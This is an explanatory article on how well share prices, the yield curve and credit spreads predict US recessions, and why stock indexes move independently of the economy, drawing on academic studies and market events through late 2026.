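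Liu and Moench (2016), in *What predicts US recessions?*, compared more than 30 indicators by the area under the ROC curve. They found that the S&P 500's return over the past year gave the largest improvement on the term spread at three and six months, but that the spread was hard to beat at longer horizons. The working-paper version (Liu and Moench, 2014) gives the out-of-sample scores below. The authors estimated the models on monthly data from January 1959 to August 1985 and tested them on data from then to December 2011.

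| Months ahead | Term spread now | Adding the spread six months earlier | Also adding the S&P 500's one-year return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Not among the best three additions |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.88 | Not among the best three additions |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Not among the best three additions |

A score of 0.96 is nearly perfect, and it comes from a period in which share prices did badly at predicting growth. But the test period contains only three recessions, and Liu and Moench report the best performers from a long list of predictors, some of which would do well by chance. Estrella and Mishkin's earlier work supports the S&P 500 result, since it found share prices useful at the same horizons with older data.

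The test also gives credit for something easier than predicting the start of a recession, because the model has to identify every month of it. The three recessions lasted 34 months in all, and 25 of those months were the fourth month of a recession or later. A forecast made three months ahead for any of those 25 months was made after the recession had started, when share prices had usually fallen a long way. Much of the S&P 500's contribution may therefore come from showing that a recession is under way and will last a few more months. That is still useful because NBER makes its announcements so late.

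The term spread has the opposite weakness. Once the Fed starts to cut short-term rates, the yield curve steepens again, and a model that uses only the current spread gives a lower recession probability just as the economy deteriorates. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, cites a well-known yield-curve model that put the chance of a recession at 50% in April 2007. By 20 August 2008, eight months into the recession and weeks before the worst of the financial crisis, its estimate was 0.1%. This is why Liu and Moench's three-month forecasts improved so much when they added the spread from six months earlier, which shows whether the curve was recently flat or inverted.

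One other stock-market figure, the amount that investors had borrowed from their brokers to buy shares, improved forecasts 18 months ahead, but the gain over today's spread alone was not statistically significant out of sample. Liu and Moench treat this borrowing as a measure of debt in the financial system. It reflects how investors pay for their shares rather than what they expect of the economy.

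### Do shares lag behind bonds?

If shareholders saw recessions coming as early as the yield curve suggests they could, share prices would fall about a year ahead. Moench and Stein (2025), in *Equity premium predictability over the business cycle*, traced average US share returns around the eleven recessions between 1951 and 2020. They measured the S&P 500's return, including dividends, minus the return on Treasury bills, as a yearly rate.

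Between twelve and seven months before the economy's peak, shares returned 7.8% at a yearly rate. This was close to their average in expansions, so an investor a year before a typical recession would have noticed nothing unusual in share prices. Shares then lost money at a yearly rate of 7.5% in the last six months before the peak and 16.4% in the six months that began with it. Over the next six months they gained at a yearly rate of 3.8%. Moench and Stein call this pattern a V. The actual six-month losses were about half the yearly rates, roughly 4% before the peak and 8% after it, so about two-thirds of the fall came after the peak.

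The yield curve, by contrast, had usually flattened or inverted by then. Moench and Stein therefore used recession probabilities from the bond market to forecast share returns. If share prices already reflected what bond yields implied about the economy, those probabilities should have been of little use. In out-of-sample tests starting in 1980, they often explained more than 10% of the variation in share returns over the following year, which is high for this literature. An investor who moved in and out of shares according to the best versions of the model would have earned about 0.85 units of return per unit of risk, compared with 0.50 for one who held shares throughout. They found similar results for the United Kingdom, Germany and France.

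They suggest that shareholders are slow to process the information. The low returns could also have come about because investors required higher returns as recessions approached, which pushes prices down, and the authors attribute part of the effect to this in their own breakdown. Either way, share prices before these recessions did not reflect everything a forecaster could have learned from bonds. The best results also depend on correcting for a shift in the average term spread in 1982, which an investor would have needed a few years to notice. The data end in December 2020, shortly before the yield curve's worst failure.

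### The inversion of 2022–24

Moench and Stein report that an inverted yield curve preceded every US recession from the end of the Second World War to 2020. The curve inverted again in the autumn of 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised short-term rates quickly to fight inflation, and stayed inverted until late 2024. The New York Fed publishes a monthly recession probability from a probit model whose only input is the gap between the 10-year and three-month Treasury yields. In the spring of 2023, the model's estimate of the chance of a recession twelve months later was about 70%.

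No recession came. Michaillat's list of NBER recessions, which runs to August 2026, has none after 2020. NBER has never taken much more than a year to announce a peak, so it is very unlikely to announce one now for 2023 or 2024.

One failed 70% forecast does not discredit a model, but this one scored badly. Forecasters often score a probability by the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for a recession, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.49 when no recession follows. A forecast that ignored the yield curve and used the long-run share of months in recession, about 9%, would have scored less than 0.01. The length of the inversion adds little evidence about the model, because the monthly forecasts made in 2023 were all in effect about the same recession.

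One explanation is that the curve can invert even when investors don't foresee a recession. They may expect interest rate cuts because they think a recession is coming, or because they think high inflation will subside, and inflation was high in 2022 and 2023. A model estimated mostly on episodes in which falling inflation and recession came together cannot separate these two reasons for an inversion.

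*Recession Signals and Business Cycle Dynamics* (Kiley, 2023) identified a related problem before the outcome was known. The yield curve tends to be flat when unemployment is low and the economy has little room left to grow. The curve's apparent predictive power in a model that contains nothing else therefore comes partly from the state of the labor market. Kiley added unemployment, inflation, a corporate bond spread and a composite leading indicator, and concluded that models based on the curve alone exaggerate its signal. The difference between the two kinds of model is often small, but it was large in 2022.

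The additional indicators did not guarantee a better forecast, however. Early in 2022, the steep yield curve and strong economic momentum suggested almost no risk of recession. Low unemployment and high inflation pointed to a high risk, but no recession followed. Indicators unrelated to financial markets also failed in this period. Many rules for detecting recessions from labor-market data mistook the slowdown of 2023–24 for a recession, according to Michaillat, whose own algorithm made the same mistake when tested on the episode.

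The fall in share prices in 2022 was a false alarm, but it ended sooner than the yield curve's. The S&P 500 reached its low in October 2022, about when the yield curve inverted, and then recovered. A short-horizon model like Liu and Moench's would have lowered its recession probability once the index's one-year return turned positive in 2023, while the curve was still deeply inverted.

### Credit spreads and the excess bond premium

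The bond market's other main signal, the credit spread, has been no more stable. Between 1959 and 1988, the gap between yields on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and Treasury bills predicted growth very well. But it did not rise sharply before the recession of 1990, and in 2001 it was small and shrinking. Although it had looked useful in sample, in Estrella and Mishkin's out-of-sample tests it predicted recessions less accurately at every horizon than assuming a constant probability.

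Later researchers had more success with junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with a high risk of default. Their spread widened before the 1990 recession, but the timing may have been a coincidence. Stock and Watson cite the economist John Duca, who attributed the widening to a crisis among savings institutions that had to sell their junk bonds when there were few buyers.

Gilchrist and Zakrajšek made the most influential attempt to improve the credit spread as a forecasting tool, in a 2012 study that Kiley discusses. They estimated how much of the spread on company bonds the borrowers' default risk could justify, and called the rest the excess bond premium. If a company's bonds yield three percentage points more than Treasuries and its default risk justifies two, the premium is one point. The premium measures the extra yield lenders demand for bearing the risk, and it can rise even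 when no company has become more likely to default.

Most of the spread's ability to forecast the economy came from this premium. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek had calculated it by removing estimated default risk from the spread, so the result counts against the view that credit spreads predict recessions because lenders foresee defaults. A more natural explanation is that when lenders become less willing to take risks, companies find it harder to borrow, and investment and hiring fall. On this reading, the premium is partly a cause of the downturn, and a low premium shows only that lenders are willing to take risks, as they have been before some financial crises.

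### What share prices add to current models

Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, used 122 monthly US series that start in 1960 to forecast recessions, and tested the forecasts on the years from 1990 to 2024. They replaced each series with a yes-or-no indicator of whether it was unusually weak by its own historical standards. Although this discards most of the detail in the data, forecasts from the indicators were mostly better than those from the original figures, even when the original figures went into a machine-learning model.

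The authors avoid the ROC score because it penalizes false alarms too lightly when recessions are rare. They instead use the share of a model's alarms that are correct, averaged over every possible share of recession months caught. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.086 because the economy was in recession in 36 of the 420 months they tested.

| Indicators used, as on/off switches | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
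|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread alone | 0.264 | 0.334 | 0.384 |
| Ten standard indicators, including the S&P 500 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 0.451 |
| All 122 series | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 |

Ten indicators did at least as well as 122, which supports Estrella and Mishkin's advice to keep models small. Adding the other nine indicators to the term spread again helps more at the shorter horizon, nearly tripling the score three months ahead but adding little twelve months ahead. The S&P 500 is only one of the nine, which also include employment, housing starts and retail sales, and Billakanti and Shin did not test the set without it.

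They do report how much weight the large model gave to each part of the economy in the year before each of the four recessions since 1990. Stock-market series had 5% to 6%, while interest rates and spreads had 24% to 27%, and the labor market had about the same. The stock market's small total is unsurprising because it supplies only a handful of the 122 series, and weight does not directly measure usefulness. Even so, the S&P 500 and its dividend yield were both among the ten most important indicators three months ahead. In the machine-learning model, the stock market's weight fell from 6.3% before the 1990 recession to 1.9% before the 2020 one, though they suspect that such shifts reflect overfitting.

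Forecasters who only want to know whether a recession has begun may not need share prices. Michaillat's algorithm uses just two series, the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate. In simulated real-time tests on the six recessions since 1978, its first warning came, on average, about a month after the recession began and 5.2 months before NBER announced it. Its estimated probability of a recession for August 2026 was 0%.

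Forecasting a recession a year ahead remains very hard with any of these tools. At twelve months, the best of Billakanti and Shin's main models had a squared-error score of 0.086 (lower is better). A constant forecast of an 8.6% chance of recession every month from 1990 to 2024 would have scored 0.078, although nobody in 1990 could have known that 8.6% was the right number.

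## Why do share prices move when the economic outlook does not?

Share prices improve recession forecasts for the next few months, but five of the thirteen bear markets since 1945 came without a recession. Prices can fall by a fifth even when investors don't expect a recession, because a share's value depends much more on the return investors require and on profits many years away than on business conditions over the next year or two.

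### The cost of a recession and the cost of a higher discount rate

If investors expect payouts to grow at the same rate g forever, the sum of discounted payouts shortens to:

P = D / (r − g)

Suppose next year's payout (D) is 4, the discount rate (r) is 7%, and payouts grow at 3% a year (g). The share is then worth D / (r − g) = 4 / 0.04 = 100.

Suppose a recession cuts payouts by a quarter for two years, followed by a full recovery. Shareholders lose about 1 in each year, so the price falls by about 2, to 98. If there is no recession but investors start to require a return of 8% rather than 7%, the price falls to 4 / 0.05, or 80. That loss is about ten times as large, even though nobody has changed their forecast of company earnings.

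The one-quarter cut in payouts would have to last about 42 years to lower the share price by 20 on its own. The longest US recession since 1945 lasted a year and a half. So share prices can fall a lot without investors expecting much less output. But the price falls to 80 only if investors want the extra percentage point permanently. If they wanted it for only two years, the price would fall by about 2, the same as in the recession.

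Actual recessions show a similar gap between payouts and prices. *Recessions and the stock market* (Kroencke, 2022) covers 42 recessions in 14 countries since 1951, excluding those that came with a financial crisis. Within four quarters of the start, dividends had fallen by an average of 13% after inflation, and share prices by 30%. Even if investors had expected dividends never to recover, the formula would give a price fall of only 13%. The rest of the fall means that investors paid about a fifth less for each dollar of dividends. In the example, a one-point rise in r − g would produce that drop.

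### Shiller's test

In the 1970s, most financial economists assumed that the discount rate for shares hardly changed. If so, share prices move only when investors learn something about future payouts. The economist Robert Shiller tested this by checking whether payouts had ever varied enough to justify the price movements.

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, calculated what a buyer with perfect foresight would have paid for the index in each year since 1871. This hindsight value is the sum of the dividends that companies went on to pay, discounted at a constant rate. The price should be investors' best forecast of it:

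hindsight value = price + forecast error

If the forecast is a good one, its errors have no connection with the forecast itself. Otherwise investors could improve it, for example by lowering every high forecast a little. The variances of two unconnected quantities add up, so:

variance of hindsight value = variance of price + variance of error

A variance cannot be negative, so the price cannot vary more than the hindsight value. Suppose a payout is equally likely to be 80 or 120. Someone who knows nothing more should forecast 100 every time, and someone who knows the answer will forecast 80 or 120, but no sensible forecaster would swing between 50 and 150.

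Shiller found that share prices did swing like that. The table gives the standard deviations, after he had removed inflation and long-run growth.

| | Standard & Poor's index, 1871–1979 | Dow Jones companies, 1928–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 145.5 | 982.6 |
| Standard deviation of price | 50.1 | 355.9 |
| Standard deviation of hindsight value | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Ratio of the two deviations | 5.6 | 13.3 |

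The hindsight value is steady because it averages decades of dividends, so a few bad years change it little. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the Standard & Poor's index were well below their long-run path in only four years, by 10% to 25%. Dividends did not fall enough afterwards to justify the crash of 1929–32.

Shiller also asked how much the discount rate would have to move to explain the prices. For the longer series, the rate's standard deviation would have to be at least 4.4 percentage points, which implies a normal range of about −4% to 13.5% a year after inflation. Shiller thought this range implausibly wide.

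### Statistical objections

Economists soon criticized the test. An average of decades of dividends changes slowly, so even a century of data contains only a few of its swings, and measuring them around the sample's own average tends to understate their size. Flavin (1983), in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, showed that this bias makes prices look too volatile even in a perfectly rational market, and that it can be severe in small samples. Correcting for it removed much of the evidence for excess volatility in bonds. Flavin's corrected estimates did not cover shares, but the same bias affects Shiller's test of them.

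Another objection is that Shiller, by removing a fixed growth path, assumed investors knew dividends would return to it. If dividends have no fixed path, a bad year may lower every later dividend, and a large fall in prices is reasonable. West (1988), in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, answered this with a test of yearly surprises in prices and dividends that remains valid without a fixed path. The variance of price surprises was still up to twenty times its theoretical limit, or about 4.5 times in standard deviations. This is not far below the 5.4 times that Shiller had found for yearly surprises in the longer series.

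A subtler problem is that nobody knows how much information investors have. Well-informed investors would change their forecasts often, and poorly informed ones hardly at all, so the gap that chance alone could produce between the two variances depends on how much investors know. LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in *Volatility*, concluded that Shiller's simple comparison has no valid threshold for statistical significance. This conclusion is more credible because LeRoy and Richard Porter had devised a similar test independently of Shiller and had also found prices too volatile.

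Investors may also have had good reason to fear disasters that never came. Shiller (2014) concedes in *Speculative Asset Prices* that investors in 1932 might have thought the government would seize companies without compensation. Tests based on the dividends companies actually paid cannot rule this out. But Shiller asks why such fears would come and go often enough to produce all the market's swings.

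The same lecture shows how little anyone can know about the right level of share prices. Shiller calculated two hindsight values for 2013, each using a guess about later dividends. The value was 1,292 if real dividends grew by 5.1% a year, the average of the previous ten years, and 669 if they grew by 2.5%, the average of the previous thirty. The actual index, adjusted for inflation, ranged from 1,494 to 1,802 that year.

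Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated the original test on data from 1963 to 2018 and found that excess volatility was still strong but had diminished. LeRoy and Steigerwald thought that research on whether past data can predict share returns gave better evidence against a constant discount rate. In that research, several years of poor returns tended to precede several good ones, and vice versa, though this pattern may depend heavily on the 1930s.

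### Splitting prices into growth and returns

John Campbell and Shiller supplied the tool that most economists now use for this question. They started from the definition of a return, which is next year's price plus next year's dividend, divided by today's price. Rearranging it gives today's price relative to dividends in terms of next year's dividend growth, next year's return and next year's price relative to dividends. Doing the same for next year's ratio, and for every one after it, gives:

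p − d ≈ constant + Σ ρʲ⁻¹ Δdₜ₊ⱼ − Σ ρʲ⁻¹ rₜ₊ⱼ, for j = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p − d is the logarithm of the price–dividend ratio, and Δd and r are dividend growth and the return on shares in each later year. The constant ρ is about 0.96, so each year counts for slightly less than the one before. The formula implies that if shares are expensive relative to their dividends, either dividends will grow quickly or returns will be low. It leaves out the only other possibility, a bubble in which the ratio keeps rising forever.

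This is almost an accounting identity, so it holds both for actual outcomes and for what investors expect, even if those expectations are irrational. Researchers can use it to split the variation in the price–dividend ratio into a part associated with dividend growth and a part associated with returns.

Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*, divided the variation in the ratio this way for US shares from 1947 to 2009, using returns and dividend growth over the following 15 years. Returns accounted for 101% of the variation, dividend growth for 11%, and the ratio's level 15 years later for −11%. Cochrane treated the two small figures as zero. High prices had been followed by poor returns rather than unusually fast dividend growth. Cochrane notes that economists in the 1970s would have guessed the opposite.

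A one-point rise in the dividend yield (the dividend divided by the price) preceded returns nearly four points higher over the next year. In the worked example, the price fall from 100 to 80 raises the yield from 4% to 5%. One extra point of return is enough to explain that fall because the example assumes it lasts forever. In practice, the extra return is larger at first and then fades. Cochrane also found the pattern in bonds, currencies and houses. High house prices relative to rents preceded low returns rather than rising rents.

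There are two reasons to be cautious about the 101% figure. Sixty-three years of data contain only about four separate 15-year periods, and Cochrane gave no margins of error for the long-run figures. The result also concerns the price–dividend ratio, not the price itself. If dividends and prices both fall by 10%, the ratio doesn't change. Cochrane estimated that as much as half of the variation in yearly price changes accompanies changes in current dividends, which is consistent with Fama's finding of a strong link between share returns and later production. News about business moves share prices, but it explains little of why shares are cheap or expensive relative to dividends.

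The division cannot show why returns vary. Eugene Fama argues that people become less willing to take risks in bad times, when they may lose their jobs or homes, so they buy shares only if they expect a higher return. Shiller thinks the swings are too large for that and attributes them to waves of optimism and pessimism. Cochrane (2013), in an essay on the Nobel prize that Fama and Shiller shared with Lars Peter Hansen, argued that these regressions cannot determine which explanation is right. In his view, attributing a high price to lower risk aversion is as empty as saying "the Gods must be pleased", unless someone measures risk aversion independently.

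### Mistaken forecasts of profits

Cochrane's division uses actual dividends as a stand-in for what investors had expected, which works only if investors make no systematic mistakes. Delao and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, used surveys instead. For expected profits and dividends, they added up stock analysts' forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500. For expected returns, they mainly used a quarterly survey of chief financial officers.

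| Evidence | Ratio explained | Share from growth | Share from returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened over the next 15 years, 1947–2009 (Cochrane) | Price to dividends | 11% | 101% |
| Survey forecasts, 2003–2015 (Delao and Myers) | Price to dividends | At least 93% | Negligible |
| Survey forecasts, 1976–2015 (Delao and Myers) | Price to earnings | At least 63% | Negligible |

The surveys almost reverse Cochrane's result. When shares were expensive, analysts expected fast growth, and the finance chiefs expected, if anything, slightly higher returns. But the analysts' forecasts were too optimistic when shares were expensive and too pessimistic when shares were cheap.

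Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose investors always require a 7% return, but in a boom they raise their forecast of growth from 3% to 4%. The share price rises from 100 to 4 / 0.03, or 133. Growth then turns out to be 3%, and investors go back to their old forecast. A year later the price is 103, and someone who bought at 133 has lost about a fifth, even after receiving the dividend. An economist looking back sees a high price followed by ordinary growth and a poor return, and may conclude that investors had been content with a low return, because the share would also have been worth 133 if they had required only 6% and kept their growth forecast at 3%.

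Forecasts for the next two years accounted for 65% of the variation in the price–dividend ratio, and one-year forecasts alone accounted for 39%. Near-term forecasts can matter this much when a change in dividends lasts. If next year's dividend rises by 10% and later dividends grow from that higher level, every future payout is 10% larger and so is the value of the share. The recession in the earlier example reduced the share's value by only 2 because it ended in a full recovery.

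The same pair went further in *Real Cash Flow Expectations and Asset Prices* (2021), concluding that systematic errors about short-term earnings growth and long-term inflation were the main driver of share and bond prices, and that changing discount rates explained little. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer have also used analysts' forecasts to argue that changing and often mistaken expectations of profits explain much of the movement in share prices.

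### Doubts about the surveys

Analysts are not the investors who set prices, and they can see share prices when they write their forecasts. If an analyst raises a forecast because the market has risen, the forecast does not explain the rise. The dividend forecasts also go back only to 2003, and Delao and Myers had to use a simple rule about how expectations fade to estimate them beyond two years.

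Another weakness of the price–earnings result is that some of the 63% may reflect swings in profits rather than in prices. When profits collapse for a year, the ratio jumps because its denominator has shrunk, and analysts predict a rebound. Expected growth and the ratio then rise together even if the share price has fallen.

Survey respondents may also give extra weight to outcomes in which money would be especially valuable to them, such as a slump, instead of giving a plain forecast. Apparent pessimism about profits would then partly reflect dislike of risk. This idea can be tested with surveys of returns. Adam, Matveev and Nagel point out that respondents who fully adjusted for risk in this way would name the risk-free interest rate when asked what return they expected from shares.

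Kroencke looked for mistaken pessimism in recessions and did not find it in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When US recessions began, the forecasters cut their growth estimates mainly for the current and next quarters, and barely changed their estimates for three quarters ahead. A short slump should do little damage to share prices, so Kroencke concluded that investors had probably started to require higher returns. However, Kroencke used the forecasters' estimates of GDP growth, not profits, and could not rule out that investors had lowered their expectations for the following decade.

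Kroencke's other evidence is that share prices became much more erratic in recessions. The variance of price changes rose to 2.1 times its earlier level, compared with 1.7 times for dividend growth. In the United States alone, the figure for prices was 4.8 times. If investors had only been responding to more uncertain dividends, the two variances should have risen about equally, so investors probably became more averse to risk as well. Yet standard theories of changing risk aversion don't fit the evidence well either. When Kroencke simulated recessions in a leading one, by Campbell and Cochrane, the variance of price changes rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level.

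Rational caution does not easily explain why returns are predictable around recessions. Moench and Stein found that shares did badly as recessions approached, even though bond yields had usually signaled the danger already. If investors had understood the risk, they would have marked shares down at once and then earned higher returns than usual for holding them. Slow or mistaken expectations fit this pattern better.

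The debate is unsettled. The surveys suggest that investors' profit forecasts do matter to share prices, but the evidence from recessions suggests that the worst falls are hard to explain by those forecasts alone.

### What a fall in prices is worth to a forecaster

If share prices drop by 20% because investors require a higher return, the fall contains almost no forecast of output. It may still slow the economy by making it more expensive for companies to raise money, as a high excess bond premium seems to do. A forecaster should treat the fall as a sign of how nervous investors are, and look at lending and investment to see whether it is harming the economy.

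If gloomier profit forecasts caused the fall, it reflects a prediction about business, but probably an exaggerated one. Delao and Myers found that analysts were too pessimistic when shares were cheap, so a forecaster should lower the growth estimate by less than the market seems to imply. Analysts also publish their forecasts, so there is little need to infer them from the price. If those forecasts have hardly changed since the fall, it is harder to argue that worse prospects for profits caused it. Even an accurate profit forecast is not a forecast of output, since profit margins can change and many large companies earn much of their money abroad.

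The distinction matters less for long-term investors, because cheap shares have tended to bring higher returns afterwards whether buyers had feared risk or underestimated profits.

Kroencke's results count against the idea that investors foresee the drop in dividends during recessions. The price–dividend ratio fell by 5.6% in the two quarters before recessions began, but databases usually record the price on the last day of a period and dividends as a total for the past twelve months, so dividends lag automatically. When Kroencke averaged prices over the same twelve months, prices and dividends started to fall together, at the start of the recession. The latest price is still just as useful to a forecaster, who can see it long before a year of dividends is complete.

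### Dividend futures

A dividend future is a contract whose final value depends on the dividends that an index's companies pay in a particular year. An index price combines the value of payouts in all future years, but dividend futures give each of the next few years a separate price. In the worked example, the next two years of dividends are worth about 7.3 of the index's 100. If the index fell to 80 and the value of those dividends fell by a quarter, to 5.5, they would account for only 1.8 of the loss. The other 18.2 would have to come from lower expected payouts in later years or a higher discount rate on them.

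During the pandemic crash of 2020, the economists Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen used dividend futures to separate investors' expectations of near-term growth from everything else in the index price. The method suits such a shock well, because the immediate damage to business was obvious but it was unclear how long it would last.

However, the price of a dividend future reflects both expected dividends and the compensation buyers want for the risk that companies cut them. Buyers want more compensation in a crisis, so the price can fall further than expected dividends do. Forecasters have to estimate this compensation by comparing earlier contract prices with the dividends that followed. Dividends can also fall much more than profits, because companies may cut them to save cash.

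Even the prices of near-term dividends may be too volatile. Delao and Myers cite a 2012 study in which Jules van Binsbergen, Michael Brandt and Koijen worked out those prices separately and found that they moved too much, by enough to explain a large part of the whole market's excess volatility.

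## Does a stock index represent the economy?

Even if investors forecast payouts perfectly and never changed the return they required, a share index would be a forecast only of payouts by the companies in it. Those companies employ a minority of American workers, and the largest ones have far more weight in the index than the rest. Many companies in the index also sell a lot abroad. Their shares entitle investors to profits, which can rise while wages and hiring don't.

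### The companies an index leaves out

Most private employers in the United States are not listed on a stock exchange. *Have Exchange-Listed Firms Become Less Important for the Economy?* (Schlingemann and Stulz, 2020) reports that listed companies employed 41.4% of private-sector workers outside farming in 1973 and 29.0% in 2019. Both figures are upper bounds, because companies report their worldwide staff and rarely separate out foreign employees. Since companies expanded abroad over the period, the domestic share probably fell by more.

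Listed companies employ a smaller share of workers than they did in the 1970s mainly because the economy has moved from factories to services. Manufacturers need a lot of money for plant and equipment, and selling shares is a good way to raise it. Clinics and schools need much less. In 2019 listed companies employed 79.6% of manufacturing workers but only 3.6% of workers in education and health services. Between 1973 and 2019 manufacturing lost more than 30% of its jobs, while education and health went from about a quarter as many workers as manufacturing to 2.4 times as many. If manufacturing had grown as fast as education and health, listed companies would employ as large a share of workers as they did in the 1970s. In the published version, Schlingemann and Stulz (2022) also attribute the decline to manufacturers moving production abroad.

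This gap mattered in 2026. *Suddenly, Wall Street is worried that the U.S. economy is more 'vulnerable'* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the economist Mark Zandi, who put average job growth over the previous year at about 40,000 a month, and at essentially zero without healthcare. Nearly all the new jobs were therefore in healthcare, where hardly anyone works for a listed company.

A company can also have a high market value without employing many people. In most years of the 1970s and early 1980s, differences in employee numbers explained more than half of the variation in listed companies' market values, but in three of the four years to 2019 they explained less than a fifth. Schlingemann and Stulz also compared each company's share of total market value with its share of listed companies' employees. The gap between the two tended to be widest when stock prices were very high or very low relative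 to past profits, because extreme valuations affect some industries much more than others. An index is therefore a poor guide to jobs at a market peak.

The results for output are less damning. Listed companies contribute less to GDP than they did in the 1970s, but a company's market value is about as good a guide to its own contribution as it was then. Each company's contribution is an estimate, because most companies don't disclose their wage bills. An unrepresentative index can still give a useful warning. Recessions hit factories harder than hospitals, so an index with too many manufacturers may react more to a coming recession than a representative one would.

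### How a few companies move the index

Suppose seven companies make up a third of the value of a 500-company index. If their shares rise 30% and those of the other 493 fall 5%, the index gains 6.7%. An equal-weighted index of the same companies, which counts each one the same, loses 4.5%.

The record of 6 October 2026 had a similar pattern. The S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time, but fewer than half of its stocks were above their average price over the past 200 days (Randall, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, 2026). The equal-weighted version of the index had lagged the standard one over the previous month, and healthcare, bank and industrial stocks were broadly lower. The Dow was still about 5% below its August peak (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*, 2026). Most of the gains came from technology companies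 tied to artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and six other large technology companies (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Tesla) were together worth about $25 trillion, also a record.

The stock market has been top-heavy before. Schlingemann and Stulz found that the three most valuable companies made up a much larger share of the market before 1980 than in the decades that followed, though their data end in 2019. But the largest companies then employed far more people than the largest companies do now. General Motors was the most valuable American company in 1953, and its contribution to the economy that year was several times that of the most valuable company in 2019.

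### Profits can rise without wages or output

A company with sales of $100 and costs of $90 makes a profit of $10. If it cuts its wage bill by $5 and its sales don't change, its profit rises by half, to $15. If investors pay the same price for each dollar of profit, the share price also rises by half. Output hasn't changed, and the workers are worse off.

*How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) estimates how much this kind of shift has contributed to the value of US companies' shares. After inflation, that value rose 7.2% a year per person from 1989 to 2017, or about sevenfold in all. The last column of the table below divides the 7.2 percentage points in proportion to each estimated contribution.

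| Cause of the rise, 1989–2017 | Share of the rise | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income shifting to shareholders, mainly from workers | 40% | 2.9 |
| Economic growth | 25% | 1.8 |
| Investors requiring less compensation for risk | 21% | 1.5 |
| Lower interest rates | 14% | 1.0 |

At 1.8% a year, economic growth alone would have raised share values by about 65% in 28 years. The economy grew faster between 1952 and 1988, but share values grew only a third as much as they did later. These percentages depend on the paper's model, and an earlier version put the shift to shareholders at 43%. They don't contradict Cochrane's finding that returns explain nearly all the variation in the price–dividend ratio, because a higher profit share raises dividends as well as prices.

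Mark Hulbert made a rougher calculation in the October 2026 MarketWatch column that compared bear markets with recessions. A share index can be split into three parts:

price = sales per share × profit margin × price–earnings ratio

Hulbert estimated that the S&P 500 would be 45% lower if profit margins and price–earnings ratios had stayed constant over the past decade. Hulbert called this a back-of-the-envelope figure and did not give the inputs. By that estimate, changes in the two together raised the index by 82% (1 / 0.55 = 1.82), which a 30% rise in margins and a 40% rise in the ratio would produce. The estimate doesn't show that shares are overpriced, since the higher margins may last. Average margins also rise if high-margin technology companies take up more of the index, even when no company becomes more profitable.

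Hulbert also pointed out that the correlation between GDP growth and S&P 500 earnings growth has declined for six decades. The third quarter of 2026 was an extreme case. Earnings per share were 27.7% higher than a year earlier (Yardeni, 2026, *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*), while GDP grew at an annual rate of a little over 4%.

Fast growth doesn't guarantee good returns for shareholders either. Schlingemann and Stulz cite a 2012 study by Ritter of 19 countries from 1900 to 2011, in which faster-growing countries had lower share returns. Growth can benefit workers, customers and new companies instead of existing shareholders. This evidence covers whole eras, and profit shares change slowly. Both are reasons not to read a record high as proof of a strong economy, but they matter much less to whether a sudden 20% fall signals a recession.

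### Record share prices and record-low sentiment in 2026

The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index measures how households feel about their finances and the economy. It fell from 49.8 in April 2026 to 44.8 in May, according to the university's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026). Dawn's *US consumer confidence fell even further than estimated in May* (2026) reported that this was the lowest reading since the survey began in 1952. The Fiscal Times' *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar* (2026) gave the 20-year average as 78. The war with Iran had disrupted oil shipments and raised gasoline prices, and 57% of consumers mentioned high prices without being asked.

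Consumer sentiment barely recovered over the summer. On 25 September, ABC News' *Consumer sentiment drops near all-time low as prices weigh on shoppers* (2026) reported the second-lowest monthly reading in the survey's history. On 6 October, the S&P 500 set a record, 23% above its late-March low. Choe's *US stocks rise to a new record* (2026) attributed the market's strength to profits. Analysts expected earnings to be nearly 30% higher than a year earlier, enough to outweigh bond yields near their highest level in two decades.

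The pattern reversed between October and early December, when the sentiment index rose from 48.0 to 51.5 and then 55.7, while the S&P 500 fell into a correction and only partly recovered. In November, cheaper gasoline improved the finances of consumers with little wealth, according to dpa-AFX's *USA* (2026). In the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for November 2026* (2026), sentiment rose by about 6% overall but fell by 5% among the people with the largest shareholdings. A share index gives some indication of large shareholders' finances, but a typical household's mood depends more on shop and gasoline prices.

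This doesn't show that consumer sentiment forecasts the economy better than the stock market does. Sentiment's previous record low, in June 2022, came without a recession, as did that year's bear market. Politics also affects survey answers. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows that after the November elections, Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents. GDP grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, so the stock market reflected output better than sentiment did, though consumers had reason to worry about jobs.

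### The share-price fall of November 2026

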